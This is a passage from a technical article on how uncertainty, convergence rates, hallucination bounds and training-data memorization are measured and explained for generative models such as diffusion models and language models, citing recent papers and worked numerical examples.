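The calculation starts with the evaluations and works outwards:

1. The two scores of each model differ by 2, which gives a variance of 2²/2 = 2. This is the noise of the test.
2. The average scores of two models trained on the same set differ by 4, which gives a variance of 4²/2 = 8. An average of two evaluations still contains 2/2 = 1 of noise, so random starts account for 7.
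3. The averages for the three training sets are 20, 26 and 32, with a variance of 36. An average of two models still contains 8/2 = 4 from random starts and noise, so training sets account for 32.

The total variance is 32 + 7 + 2 = 41. The training sets contribute 78% of it, the random starts 17% and the test 5%. The score of a new model trained on a new dataset would have a standard deviation of about 6.4. Someone who had only training set A would find a variance of 7 + 2 = 9 and a standard deviation of 3, less than half the correct figure.

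Three training sets are far too few for a real study. If the averages are normally distributed, the estimated variance of 36 has a 95% confidence interval of about 10 to 1,400. With 20 training sets, the same estimate would have an interval of about 21 to 77. If the budget limits the number of models, it makes sense to use more training sets with two or three starts each. The sets also have to be independent, because subsets of a small pool overlap and their models differ less than models trained on independent sets would.

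Scoring every model on the same real test data makes the scores easier to compare, but any chance peculiarity of that data shifts all twelve scores together, and none of the three variances includes this error. If the 30 models at each size in the ring experiment shared one held-out set, their bands omit it too. A large test set keeps the error small, and recalculating the scores on random resamples of the test data estimates its size.

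### Why an upper bound is not enough

Training so many models takes a lot of compute, and a mathematical bound may take less. Some theorems guarantee that the distance between the learned and the true distribution is at most B, usually with a stated probability such as 95%. However, Morales and colleagues argue that such a bound does not measure uncertainty, because it describes a worst case and is often far above the actual distance.

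Suppose B is 0.5. The bound would be the same whether the distances of repeatedly trained models all lie between 0.09 and 0.11 or range from 0.05 to 0.45. Bounding the variance does little to distinguish these cases, because any quantity between 0 and 0.5 has a standard deviation of at most 0.25.

A bound that holds with 95% probability has at least 95% coverage, so it is a valid but usually very conservative confidence statement. If B is small enough, the bound can show that a model is adequate, but not how much the next training run would differ or which of two kinds of model is more consistent.

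### Tests that allow for the model's uncertainty

A goodness-of-fit test checks whether the test data could plausibly have come from the model. Its p-value is the probability that data generated by the model would fit at least as badly as the test data. Such tests usually treat the learned distribution as exact. *Learning to Validate Generative Models* (2025) does this when testing a simulator of particle collisions.

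With enough test data, every trained model fails such a test. Badaracco, Benevedes and colleagues (2026), in *An end-to-end framework for uncertainty-aware validation of generative models*, demonstrate this with a normal distribution fitted to samples from a normal distribution. They used 10 independent training samples of each size and tested each fit on 100 fresh test samples to separate the effects of training and test data. The model could represent the true distribution perfectly, but the fits failed once the test set was larger than the training set. The fitted mean is typically off by about 1/√N_train, and a test with N_test points can detect an error of about 1/√N_test, so failure at that point mostly reflects the size of the test set.

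A more useful question is whether the data could have come from any distribution within the model's uncertainty. Most of the same researchers had built a test of this kind a year earlier. Badaracco, Benevedes and colleagues (2025), in *An end-to-end pipeline for uncertainty-aware validation of generative AI*, proceeded as follows:

1. They trained 60 normalizing flows on 80,000 points, giving each flow its own random start and its own resample of the data.
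2. They combined the 60 densities into a weighted average, chose the weights that fitted best, and estimated how much these weights would vary with other data.
3. They fitted the result to separate test data in two ways. In one fit, only the weights could move, with a penalty for moving further than their uncertainty made plausible. In the other, 100 narrow Gaussian bumps could also change the density locally.
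4. They compared the likelihoods of the two fits. A large improvement from the bumps means that the data contain a discrepancy that different weights cannot explain.
5. They repeated the comparison on 99 artificial datasets generated from the ensemble, to see how large an improvement arises by chance.

The true distribution was a two-dimensional Gaussian. A single flow differed from it by 20.29 standard deviations of the test, and the ensemble, treated as exact, by 4.13. Averaging the flows therefore produced most of the improvement, but the test still rejected the model. It stopped rejecting the model only when the ensemble's weights were allowed to vary to account for their uncertainty, which reduced the difference to 0.92 standard deviations, with a p-value of 0.18.

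A model can pass the test because it is good or because its stated uncertainty is so wide that almost anything would pass, so the pipeline checks coverage separately. The 68% intervals for the two means contained the true values in 61.3% and 68.7% of 284 synthetic datasets, which Badaracco and colleagues consider close to the stated level. If those datasets were independent, 61.3% is about 2.4 standard errors below 68%, which suggests slight overconfidence. The task was also very easy, because a flow starts from Gaussian noise and only had to shift and rescale it.

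In the 2026 work, Badaracco and colleagues tried harder distributions, with 100,000 training points each. For a two-dimensional distribution with two peaks and a long tail, an ensemble of 128 flows still passed with 200,000 test points when its uncertainty was allowed for, but failed completely by 100,000 when it was treated as exact. They then tested particle jets, the sprays of particles produced in collisions, which a neural network had summarized in four numbers. All the ensembles failed by about 20,000 test jets, and allowing for uncertainty made no difference. Changing the weights can correct an error only if some of the flows don't make it.

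They had more success with a mixture of Gaussians, which is simple enough that they could calculate the uncertainty of every parameter. To calibrate the test, they generated new training sets from the fitted mixture, refitted the model to each and repeated the test. For the jets, the mixture passed with up to about 20,000 test points, roughly ten times as many as when they treated it as exact. A mixture with too few components failed with fewer test points, because the estimated uncertainty does not include the error from the model being too simple. The method also works only when there are few dimensions, because the number of parameters in each component grows with the square of the number of dimensions.

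Diefenbacher and colleagues recommend measuring how large the discrepancies are and where they occur. They place less weight on whether a model passes or fails, since every model fails eventually. One way to measure the discrepancies is to train a classifier to distinguish real from generated samples. If the classifier gives a sample a probability C of being real, C/(1 − C) estimates the ratio of the real to the generated density at that sample. The ratio would be 2 for old faces from the earlier generator, which made half as many of them as it should. But the classifier also learns from finite data, so it may miss differences.

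No general method yet exists for checking the uncertainty estimates. Diefenbacher and colleagues explain that generating many datasets from one model tests only the sampling noise, while comparing the model with several real validation sets tests every source of error. The second method requires a lot of real data, and people often use a generative model because producing such data takes too many resources.

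## How fast should the error fall as examples are added?

A model's error falls faster when it has less to learn. The simplest case is a model with few parameters, such as a normal distribution with a known standard deviation σ and an unknown mean. The average of n examples estimates the mean with a standard error of σ/√n. Statisticians often measure the error of the whole distribution by the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If 20% of real faces are old but only 10% of generated ones are, and the faces are otherwise alike, the distance is 0.1. The distance between the fitted normal distribution and the true one is about 0.32/√n on average, so it shrinks at the same rate as the histogram bin's error.

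With k parameters and n examples, a model's distance from the true distribution is typically on the order of √(k/n), so halving it takes four times as many examples. This holds only if the model family can represent the true distribution. Otherwise, some bias remains however many examples are added.

Nobody has a formula with a few parameters for photographs. A weaker assumption is that the density is smooth, so that nearby points have similar densities. The smoothness s counts, roughly, how many derivatives of the density have a limited size. With s = 1 there is a limit on the slope, and with s = 2 on the curvature as well. If smoothness is all we know about a density in d dimensions, the best total variation distance that a method can guarantee shrinks in proportion to

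n^(−s/(2s + d)).

### Why dimensions cost so many examples

We can see where this rate comes from by dividing a cube with sides of length 1 into cells of width h and estimating the density in each cell from the examples that land there. Using one estimate for a whole cell blurs the density, which causes an error of about h^s (for s above 1, this takes a slightly more sophisticated average). Each cell contains about nh^d examples, so its count has a relative error of about 1/√(nh^d) by chance. Smaller cells reduce the blur but increase the chance error. The best compromise makes the two errors equal, which gives h = n^(−1/(2s + d)) and the error above.

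With a million examples and s = 2, the best cells in two dimensions are 0.1 wide. Each of the 100 cells holds about 10,000 examples, and the error is about 0.01, ignoring constants. In 20 dimensions, the best cells are 0.56 wide, more than half the width of the cube. There are still 100,000 of them, with only ten examples each, and the error is about 0.32.

Statisticians call this the minimax rate. They judge each method by its average error on the distribution where that error is largest, and the minimax error is the smallest worst-case error any method can achieve. To prove that no method does better, they take a smooth density and add either a bump or a dip in every cell, too small for anyone to tell which from n examples. Any method then guesses wrong in a sizeable share of the cells. No neural network, however large, can guarantee a faster rate from smoothness alone.

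Halving the error multiplies the required number of examples by 2^((2s + d)/s), which equals 4 × 2^(d/s).

| Dimensions | s = 1 | s = 2 | s = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 8 | 6 |
| 10 | 4,096 | 128 | 23 |
| 20 | 4.2 million | 4,096 | 128 |

For a colour photograph of 256 × 256 pixels, with its 196,608 dimensions and s = 2, the multiple has almost 30,000 digits.

### Diffusion models and the dimension of the data

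Oko, Akiyama and Suzuki (2023) proved in *Diffusion Models are Minimax Optimal Distribution Estimators* that diffusion models can attain the minimax rate up to logarithmic factors. They assumed that the density is smooth, zero outside a bounded region, and above some positive constant everywhere inside it. The last assumption excludes data in well-separated clusters, where the density between clusters is close to zero.

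Such a proof has to bound the error of a score learned from n examples, then bound how much this error accumulates over the denoising steps. Most earlier theory did only the second part and assumed the score was accurate. Cai and Li (2025), in *Minimax Optimality of the Probability Flow ODE for Diffusion Models*, did both for samplers that add no fresh noise while denoising, which are the most common kind in practice. They did not need to assume that the density stays above some minimum, but they did assume that s is at most 2 and that extreme values are about as rare as in a normal distribution. They also calculated the score with a formula that averages over the training examples, so their result does not apply directly to a trained network.

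These rates would be far too slow for photographs if d were the number of pixel values, but photographs occupy very little of the space of possible images. If you photograph a lamp from every direction at a fixed distance, two angles determine all 196,608 values in each picture, so the pictures form a two-dimensional surface. The intrinsic dimension of the data is the number of coordinates needed to describe it locally.

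For data on such a surface, the total variation distance is too strict, since it takes its maximum value of 1 even when every generated sample is very close to the surface but not on it. Researchers often use the Wasserstein distance instead, which is the smallest average distance the samples of one distribution must move to turn it into the other. Chakraborty, Berthet and Bartlett (2026) proved in *Generalization Properties of Score-matching Diffusion Models for Intrinsically Low-dimensional Data* that a diffusion model's Wasserstein error can fall roughly as n^(−1/d*), where d* is a version of the intrinsic dimension. They assumed independent examples, a limit on how common extreme values are, and a noise schedule without abrupt changes, but they did not assume that the density is smooth. Without smoothness the rate is slow, and at an intrinsic dimension of 20, halving the error takes about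 a million times as many examples.

Wu and Cai (2026), in *Diffusion Models Are Statistically Optimal for Learning Low-Dimensional Multi-Modal Distributions*, allowed the data to form separate clusters, each in its own flat subspace. They found that the error falls as n^(−1/k), where k is the dimension of the largest subspace and is at least 2. The number of pixels affects the error only by a constant factor. They assumed that every cluster has a reasonable share of the data, that extreme values are rare within each cluster, and that the subspaces are distinct enough to identify exactly from the examples. They tested part of the theory with 50,000 points from 128 three-dimensional subspaces in a 48-dimensional space. As the noise decreased, the error of the score grew about as slowly as the theory predicts for three dimensions. Like Cai and Li, they used a formula for the score, which they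 describe as a device for the proof.

Chakraborty and colleagues trained diffusion models on 1,000 to 10,000 pictures of dogs, soap bubbles and goldfish. They generated the pictures with an existing GAN, varying either 10 or 100 of its 128 input coordinates and setting the rest to zero. Models trained on the 10-coordinate pictures had much lower FID at every training-set size, and the gap widened slightly with more data. This agrees with the theory, but the measurement is rough. They calculated FID from only 256 generated images, which inflates it, probably more for the more varied pictures. All models also trained for 50 epochs, so those with 10,000 images received ten times as many updates as those with 1,000.

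In the main theorem by Chakraborty and colleagues, the number of pixels still appears in the exponents for the size of the network and the number of noisy training images. Low intrinsic dimension reduces the number of real examples required, but the theorem's computing requirements still grow quickly with the number of pixels.

Chakraborty and colleagues also prove that the raw training set approaches the true distribution at the same rate of n^(−1/d*). A program that only replays its training examples would therefore satisfy the same kind of bound, so the bound does not show that a diffusion model learns anything beyond its examples. The rates in total variation distance are more demanding. If the true distribution is continuous, the replaying program's distance from it is always 1, because the program always outputs one of the n training points, while the true distribution produces one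 with probability 0. Experiments are needed to determine whether trained networks go beyond copying.

### From a rate to a trained model

In *Sparse Priors for Efficient Distribution Learning*, Goyal and Póczos (2026) argue that the worst case is too pessimistic for real data. They cite two estimates of the intrinsic dimension of ImageNet, at most 19 and at most 43. With 19 dimensions and smoothness s = 2, the error in total variation distance falls at a rate of n^(−2/23), so reducing it tenfold takes more than 10^11 times as many images. A rate of n^(−1/4) would require assuming s = 9.5.

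In practice, error seems to fall much faster, though the gap between theory and practice is smaller than it first appears. Goyal and Póczos cite measurements of image generators that imply an FID proportional to about n^(−0.54), so halving it takes 3.6 times as many images. But FID is a squared distance, and the distance itself falls as n^(−0.27), so halving that takes 13 times as many images. FID also compares means and covariances, which are much easier to learn than a whole distribution. Computing power also grew along with the data in the measured runs.

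Goyal and Póczos suggest that the awkward bumps and dips used in the minimax proofs rarely occur in nature. They replace the worst case with an average over distributions, weighted by how likely each is to occur. If the likely distributions are sparse enough, meaning that few variations on each are also likely, the average error is on the order of √(k/n), where k measures the sparsity. The error would then fall at the same fast rate as for a model with few parameters, although k may still be large. Their theorems assume that the weights are known exactly, and do not show how to find the weights for photographs or how to train a network that uses them.

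A more basic objection is that the proofs for neural networks assume that training minimizes the loss almost exactly. Real training adjusts millions or billions of parameters in small steps and may stop far from the best solution. Chakraborty and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds leave out this optimization error. Goyal and Póczos note that GANs also attain minimax rates in theory, yet diffusion models often work better. They suspect that the assumption of perfect optimization explains the difference.

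For the face generators trained by Karras and colleagues, how fast the error fell depended heavily on the training method. Between 2,000 and 140,000 images, FID fell roughly as n^(−0.72) without augmentation and as n^(−0.34) with it. The slope without augmentation is steeper because training on the small sets went so badly.

Even with perfect training, it is hard to predict one particular model's error from a rate, because the rate describes the average error over possible training sets for large n and leaves out a constant that may be unknown. Errors of 3n^(−1/3) and 0.3n^(−1/3) have the same rate, although the first is always ten times the second. A rate also does not show which parts of the distribution the model gets wrong. To decide whether collecting more data is worthwhile, a developer can train on subsets of several sizes and measure how fast the error falls.

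### How much probability has the training set missed?

Smoothness helps little with names, words or dates, because knowing the probability of one surname doesn't help us estimate that of the next one in the alphabet. Cho and Wu (2026), in *Minimax Optimality of Score-Entropy Discrete Diffusion*, derived the minimax rate for diffusion models that generate token sequences. Up to logarithmic factors, the KL divergence is proportional to the number of possible sequences divided by n. Because KL divergence behaves like a squared distance, this matches the √(k/n) error of a simple model with one parameter per possible sequence. Without further structure in the data, n must be at least comparable to the number of sequences for the error to be small. With a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens, there are 10^30 sequences of length ten, so no training set could be large enough.

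Language models need far less text because grammar, arithmetic and much else follow patterns. Where there is no pattern, a model can learn only what appears in its training data, so it helps to estimate how much is missing. Alan Turing devised a simple method for this, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. The estimate is the number of singletons, items that occur exactly once, divided by the number of observations.

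Let p_y be the probability of an item y. The chance that n independent draws all miss it is (1 − p_y)^n, so the expected total probability of all unseen items is

m(n) = Σ p_y(1 − p_y)^n.

After n + 1 draws, the probability that y has occurred exactly once is (n + 1)p_y(1 − p_y)^n, because y can appear in any one of the draws and must be absent from the other n. Summing over all items gives the expected number of singletons, (n + 1)m(n), and dividing by n + 1 gives exactly m(n). *Forking* (2026) uses this identity to study language models that train on the same text repeatedly. In practice, researchers count the singletons among the n observations and ignore the difference between n and n + 1.

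If we remove one observation from the dataset at random, it is new compared with the rest only if it was a singleton, meaning a value that appeared exactly once. The share of observations that are singletons therefore estimates how often the next observation will be new.

With 2,000 singletons among 10,000 observations, the estimated unseen probability is 0.2, so about one in five further observations should be something new. A model that only reproduced the observed frequencies would give this fifth of the distribution a probability of zero. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) uses a guarantee that applies to any distribution and, in this example, puts the estimate within 0.063 of the true unseen probability at least 95% of the time.

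The estimate does not show which items are missing, or whether there are a thousand or a billion. It also assumes that examples are drawn independently. Copied web pages turn singletons into repeats, which lowers the estimate. Developers usually remove duplicates, which raises it.

A larger dataset may only slowly reduce the unseen probability, which is the total probability of all items missing from the dataset. In many collections, the i-th most common item has a probability proportional to i^(−a) for some a above 1. After n draws, most of the unseen items have probabilities below about 1/n, and their total probability falls as n^(−(1 − 1/a)). If a is 1.1 and the unseen probability is 20%, ten times as much data reduces it to about 16%, and a thousand times as much to about 11%.

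### Facts that appear once

Kalai and Vempala used Good–Turing estimation to explain why language models hallucinate, meaning they produce plausible but false statements. Their theorem covers arbitrary facts, such as what someone had for lunch last Tuesday, but not systematic ones, such as 572 < 120,523, which a model can work out from rules.

They also use "calibrated" in a different sense from the coverage of an interval. Here, a model is calibrated if the statements it generates with a given probability have that same probability, on average, in real text. This is a weak requirement. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a model giving every possible text the same probability meets a version of it. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) notes that how strict the requirement is depends on how finely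 one groups the statements.

Suppose that 10,000 documents each report one lunch, and 2,000 of these reports are singletons. The argument then runs as follows:

1. By the Good–Turing estimate, about 20% of new reports would describe lunches missing from the training set.
2. A calibrated model therefore gives at least about 20% of its probability to lunches it has not seen.
3. Far more of the unseen lunches are false than true, and nothing in the training set distinguishes them. Almost all of the 20% therefore goes to false statements.

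The exact result holds with a probability of at least 99%:

hallucination rate ≥ singletons/n − miscalibration − 300 × (facts/possible falsehoods) − 7/√n.

In the example, the last term is 0.07, so even for a perfectly calibrated model, the guaranteed minimum error rate is only 13% minus the term for falsehoods. With a billion documents, the last term is negligible. Kalai and Vempala also construct a nearly calibrated model whose error rate is no higher than the singleton share, so no theorem of this kind could guarantee a much higher minimum.

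The errors concern facts that the model has never seen, and the number of singletons is used only to estimate how common these facts are. The model can still get the singletons themselves right, since it has seen them and could have memorized every one.

Besides calibration, the theorem assumes that all training documents are true and independent, that each contains at most one fact, and that the model generates text without a prompt. It also assumes that falsehoods greatly outnumber facts and that, after training, all unseen statements are about equally likely to be true. This last condition fails for someone who eats the same lunch every day, because a model can learn the habit and predict unseen lunches correctly.

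Kalai and colleagues extended the result to questions and to models that can answer "I don't know". If a fifth of the training examples are birthdays that appear only once, a model that has only been pretrained should give a wrong date on at least about a fifth of birthday questions. This assumes that people ask about each person as often as that person appears in the training text, so asking about obscure people more often would produce more errors. The correction for finite data is larger than before. With 10,000 examples it is 0.90, which is too large for the result to guarantee any errors, but with a billion it is only 0.005.

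Kalai and Vempala also explain why pretraining should produce calibration. If the probabilities a model assigns to its likeliest statements were too high, scaling them down would reduce its loss, so a model at a minimum of the loss has no such error. The loss here is the average over new text, so the argument is convincing for a model that sees most of its text once, but less so for one that has overfitted a small training set. As evidence, they cite GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after further training. They acknowledge that this is a different kind of calibration from the one in their theorem.

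Calibration may not be essential to the argument. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that the error depends on how much probability a model gives to statements outside its training set, which they call innovation. If at most one in 1,000 unseen statements is true and the model cannot tell which, a model with 20% innovation will on average produce at least 19.98% falsehoods, whether it is calibrated or not. Calibration matters only because it forces a model to innovate. A model that replays its training documents makes no errors in this setting, but it produces nothing new. Das and Srivastava also avoid the extra assumption that the original theorem needs to be informative about very large training sets.

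Experiments so far support the link in simplified settings. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, found in controlled simulations that the hallucination rate rose almost linearly with the share of facts seen only once. Giving extra weight to 312 examples, about 6% of the training set, halved the hallucination rate in some cases but made the model less calibrated. A direct test on a large language model would be difficult because it would require adding up the probabilities of the countless ways to phrase each fact.

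The theorem also does not make hallucination inevitable in finished products. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and says "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but it is not calibrated. They think hallucination persists largely because of tests that give one point for a correct answer and none for either an error or an admission of ignorance. On such a test, a random guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. If the test deducted nine points for each error, guessing would raise a model's expected score only when it was more than 90% sure.

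*Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) offers another explanation, based on limited memory. A model that may treat everything it has not seen as false only needs to remember the statements in its training set, but if it has too few parameters to store them all, it will accept many false statements as true. If this is right, a larger model trained on the same text would make fewer errors, whereas missing data limits a model of any size. Both causes can operate at once. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity as a reason models invent book and article titles. Most real titles appear many times in the training text, so their theorem gives no reason to expect errors there.

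Kalai and Vempala also apply their bound to each type of fact separately. An average over the whole training set can hide large differences between types. Suppose that 99% of the statements in a very large corpus concern well-known matters, with a singleton share of 0.1%, and the other 1% concern private lives, with a singleton share of 50%. The overall share is only 0.6%, but a model that is calibrated on both types would invent about half of its statements about private lives.

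## When does a model copy its training examples?

A language model invents facts when it gives probability to statements outside its training set. A diffusion model can fail in the opposite way, by giving nearly all its probability to the training examples. A diffusion model that minimized its training loss exactly would generate only copies of them.

### The exact minimum of the loss

Each training step for a diffusion model picks a training example xᵢ at random and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to get a noisy input y. The network then outputs D(y), an estimate of the original example, and the loss is the squared distance between D(y) and xᵢ.

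Several training examples could have led to the same y. The probability that y came from xᵢ is

wᵢ(y) = exp(−‖y − xᵢ‖²/2σ²) / Σⱼ exp(−‖y − xⱼ‖²/2σ²),

where the sum runs over all n training examples. For this y, the average loss is Σ wᵢ(y)‖D(y) − xᵢ‖². Its derivative with respect to D(y) is zero when Σ wᵢ(y)(D(y) − xᵢ) = 0. Since the weights add up to 1, the best guess is

D*(y) = Σ wᵢ(y)xᵢ.

This is an average of the training examples, weighted by how close each one is to the noisy input. *On Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Gu, Du and colleagues, 2023) gives the same result in terms of the score, which equals (D*(y) − y)/σ². This formula doesn't depend on the network, and it depends on the true distribution only through the training examples.

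Suppose the training set contains only two points on a line, −1 and 1. The formula then simplifies to D*(y) = tanh(y/σ²). With σ = 2, the best guess for an input of 0.5 is 0.12, because that much noise could easily have moved either point there. With σ = 0.5, the best guess is 0.96, because the input almost certainly came from 1.

To generate a sample, the model starts from noise and reduces σ in small steps. A sampler that adds no fresh noise moves from y to

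y′ = D*(y) + (σ′/σ)(y − D*(y))

when it reduces the noise level from σ to σ′. Halving σ therefore moves the sample halfway to the current best guess. Real samplers take smaller steps, but halving is enough to show what happens to a sample that has reached 0.5 when σ is 1.

| Noise level σ | Sample y | Best guess D*(y) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.96 |
| 0.25 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
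| 0.125 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| 0.0625 | 0.93 | 1.00 |

From here on, the distance to 1 halves at every step, so the sample ends as a copy of that training point. Every positive start ends at 1 and every negative start ends at −1. The model would output only these two values whether the training points came from a normal distribution, a uniform one or any other.

The same thing happens with thousands of photographs. As σ shrinks, the nearest training example takes all the weight, so the sampler in effect looks up the nearest neighbour, as *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models* (2026) puts it. *Does Generation Require Memorization?* (2025) concludes that if a diffusion model produces anything new, it must be because the model did not minimize the loss perfectly.

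A classifier can fit every training label and still do well on new data. Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, argue that much of the theory developed to explain this does not carry over to diffusion models, because a diffusion model that fits its training data as closely as possible only reproduces the training examples.

### How small a training set leads to copying?

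Gu and colleagues tested how close real networks come to the exact minimum. They trained a leading image model of the time on subsets of CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. They counted a generated image as a copy if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest. This threshold agrees well with human judgement. However, it can miss a copy of a photograph that appears twice in the training set, because both versions are equally close to the generated image.

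A model trained on all 50,000 images produced no copies among the 10,000 outputs checked. Models trained on 10,000 or 20,000 images produced almost none, but copying was noticeable with 5,000 or 2,000. When a model was trained on 1,000 images for ten times as long, more than 90% of its outputs were copies.

Gu and colleagues then looked for the largest training set at which at least 90% of the output was copied. This was about 1,000 images at the full resolution of 32 × 32 pixels, but about 8,000 after they shrank the photographs to 8 × 8. A wider network raised the limit at full resolution from about 1,000 to 5,000. Giving the images random labels made even a model trained on all 50,000 copy more than 65% of the time. Copying therefore depends on more than the size of the training set, and no single number of images prevents it in every case.

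### Two models that never saw the same face

A low copying rate shows that the output is new, but not that the model has learned the right distribution. Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues devised a more demanding test in *Generalization in Diffusion Models Arises from Geometry-Adaptive Harmonic Representations* (2023). They removed duplicates from a collection of celebrity faces, divided it into two subsets with no images in common, and trained a network on each. They gave both networks the same starting noise and compared the resulting faces. They repeated this with subsets of 1, 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 images.

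With up to 100 images, each network produced near copies of its own training examples, so the two outputs had little in common. With 1,000, the faces still resembled a training example but were distorted in places. With 100,000, the two networks generated nearly identical faces, which no longer resembled anything in either training set. Each network also removed noise equally well from training images and new ones. *Diffusion models under low-noise regime* (2025) repeated the experiment with another kind of diffusion model and found the same change, in which the two outputs converged between 10,000 and 100,000 images.

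A hundred thousand faces is far fewer than the worst-case convergence rates would require, so the result is strong evidence that these networks can learn something about faces in general from a realistic amount of data.

The comparison does not show that what the two networks learned is correct. Any bias they share cancels out, as in an ensemble, so the test measures only variance. Kadkhodaie and colleagues explicitly define generalization as near-zero variance and leave bias aside. They treat the quality of the images as a rough sign that the bias is small, but warn that good images do not guarantee it.

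To examine bias directly, Kadkhodaie and colleagues tested networks on artificial images for which they knew roughly what the best denoiser would do. On images made of smooth regions with smooth outlines, the networks came close to the best possible result. On another kind, the best denoiser would have kept only a few specific directions of variation, but the networks also kept some wave-like patterns that suit photographs. The architecture and training had introduced an assumption that was wrong for these images, and two networks with the same design would probably share it.

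### How much of the agreement is just the average face?

Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*, found a simpler explanation for much of the agreement. They compared trained networks with a linear denoiser, which uses only the training set's average image and the covariances between pixels. Two random halves of a large collection have almost the same averages and covariances, so linear denoisers fitted to each half produced almost the same image from the same noise. That image somewhat resembled the networks' images. When they split the data so that the averages or covariances differed, the networks agreed much less.

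Agreement between models does not measure their accuracy. The linear models agreed with each other more closely than the networks did, but they are much worse models of faces. They represent photographs as draws from a single Gaussian distribution, which produces blurry images.

The same work finds that limited training data biases the linear denoiser's output toward the average image. Along a direction in which the images have variance λ, the denoiser should multiply an input's deviation from the mean by λ/(λ + σ²), where σ² is the noise variance. With a limited training set, it behaves on average as if σ² were larger than it is. For example, if λ and σ² are both 1, the correct factor is 0.5, but if the denoiser behaves as if σ² were 1.5, the factor falls to 0.4. The effect is strongest in directions with little variance, which mostly carry fine detail.

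Wang and colleagues saw this in real networks as well. They trained pairs of networks on separate subsets of 300 to 30,000 images. Networks trained on up to 1,000 images mostly copied their training images. With 3,000, they produced new faces, but these were too smooth and too close to the average face. The missing variation returned as the training set grew, and was fully restored by about 30,000 images. Models trained on different subsets of 3,000 images would all tend to make the same error, so comparing them would not reveal it.

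The linear theory was less successful at predicting how much two networks would differ. Its predictions of which starting noise would give the largest differences had a rank correlation of only 0.33 with the actual differences at 30,000 images, and the differences were much larger than predicted.

### Copying takes time

A network may avoid copying its training examples because it has too few parameters to store them, or because training stopped before it memorized them. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of training time in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*. They trained networks with about 4 million parameters on 128 to 32,768 celebrity faces, reduced to 32 × 32-pixel greyscale images, and checked the quality and originality of the output throughout training.

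The networks needed about 100,000 training steps to produce good faces, whatever the size of the training set. They began to copy training images after about 300 steps for every image in the set. With 1,024 images, that means about 300,000 steps, so the model generates good, new faces for about 200,000 steps before it starts copying. With 32,768 images, copying would begin only after almost 10 million steps. With fewer than about 330 images, the model would start to copy before it had learned to make good faces.

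Networks with more parameters reached both points sooner. Bonnaire and colleagues tested networks with 1 million to 16 million parameters and found that doubling the width halved both times, so the smallest usable training set stayed about the same size.

In *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025) independently found the same proportionality with much larger models. They trained networks with about 500 million parameters on 2,048 to 16,384 images from CIFAR-10. By the end of training, the share of the output that was copied ranged from 1% for the largest training set to 100% for the smaller ones. But when they stopped training on the 16,384 images just before copying began, the model made no copies and had a good FID of 5.4. They found the same pattern in a diffusion model for text, trained on 64 to 1,024 short passages from Wikipedia.

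The training time needed for copying grows in proportion to n because the network has to learn a narrow pull towards each training example, on top of the broad pattern that all the examples share. Every example contributes to the broad pattern, so the network learns it at a speed that hardly depends on n. The pull towards one example accounts for only 1/n of the loss, so gradient descent learns it about n times more slowly. Favero and colleagues proved a version of this argument for kernel regression, a simpler method that behaves like certain very wide neural networks, and Bonnaire and colleagues proved one for a two-layer network in which only the second layer learns.

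Experiments disagree on whether larger training sets delay copying simply because the network sees each image less often. With 512 images per step, the network sees each image about 150,000 times in 300n steps, whatever n is. Bonnaire and colleagues tested this explanation by using the entire training set at every step, so that all the networks had seen each image equally often after the same number of steps. Those with larger training sets still began to copy later. Favero and colleagues also report that the number of images per step made almost no difference to when copying began. But in Marion and Wu's experiments, doubling the number of images per step halved the number of steps before copying, as expected if repetition were the cause. It is unclear why the results differ. At a fixed number of images per step, however, all three groups found that the time before copying grows in proportion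 to n.

Any boundary between copying and learning therefore applies to only one length of training. Wang and colleagues trained all their networks for 50,000 steps, and some of those with 3,000 images might well have started to copy with longer training. Large commercial models may copy little simply because nobody trains them for long enough. Even so, Gu and colleagues cite work that recovered some training images from Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator.

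Copying also depends on the noise level. *Beyond Sample Copying* (2026) found that the gap between a model's performance on training images and on new ones was mostly at intermediate noise levels. *Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle* (2026) measured how often a denoiser turned noisy test images into training images at each level, and the "wild middle" of its title is this same range. The two-point example suggests why. When there is a lot of noise, the best guess is a blend of all the examples, and when little noise is left, the sample has already settled near one of them, so the choice between examples happens in between.

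### Agreeing on the wrong rules

Favero and colleagues also trained two networks on separate sets of 2,048 faces and compared their outputs at many points during training. Until copying began, the two networks generated nearly identical faces from the same noise. After that, their outputs became less alike, and each network's faces came to resemble its own training images.

So two models trained on only 2,048 images each can agree if training stops early enough. But the faces they agreed on were not fully coherent. To find out what was missing, Favero and colleagues needed data with known rules, so they used an artificial grammar. Each symbol expands into a pair of symbols, each of these expands into another pair, and so on for five levels, giving strings of 32 symbols. About 10¹⁶ strings are possible. They knew from earlier work that a network needs roughly 10,000 examples to learn the rules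 at all five levels.

Two networks trained on separate sets of 1,024 strings learned the rules for combining neighbouring symbols, which take few examples to learn, but never learned the rules that relate distant parts of a string. Before they began to copy their training strings, the networks made very similar predictions because they had learned the same rules and lacked the same rules. The share of fully valid strings rose only when the networks began to copy, which was also when their predictions began to differ.

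This is a very clear case of shared bias. The networks would have looked best by agreement when most of their output was invalid, and best by validity when they had stopped producing anything new.

### Novelty and fidelity

Marion and Wu distinguish between novelty, which means that the generated samples are not copies of training examples, and fidelity, which means that they match the true distribution. A useful model needs both, since pure noise is completely novel but has no fidelity, and a model that copies has high fidelity but no novelty.

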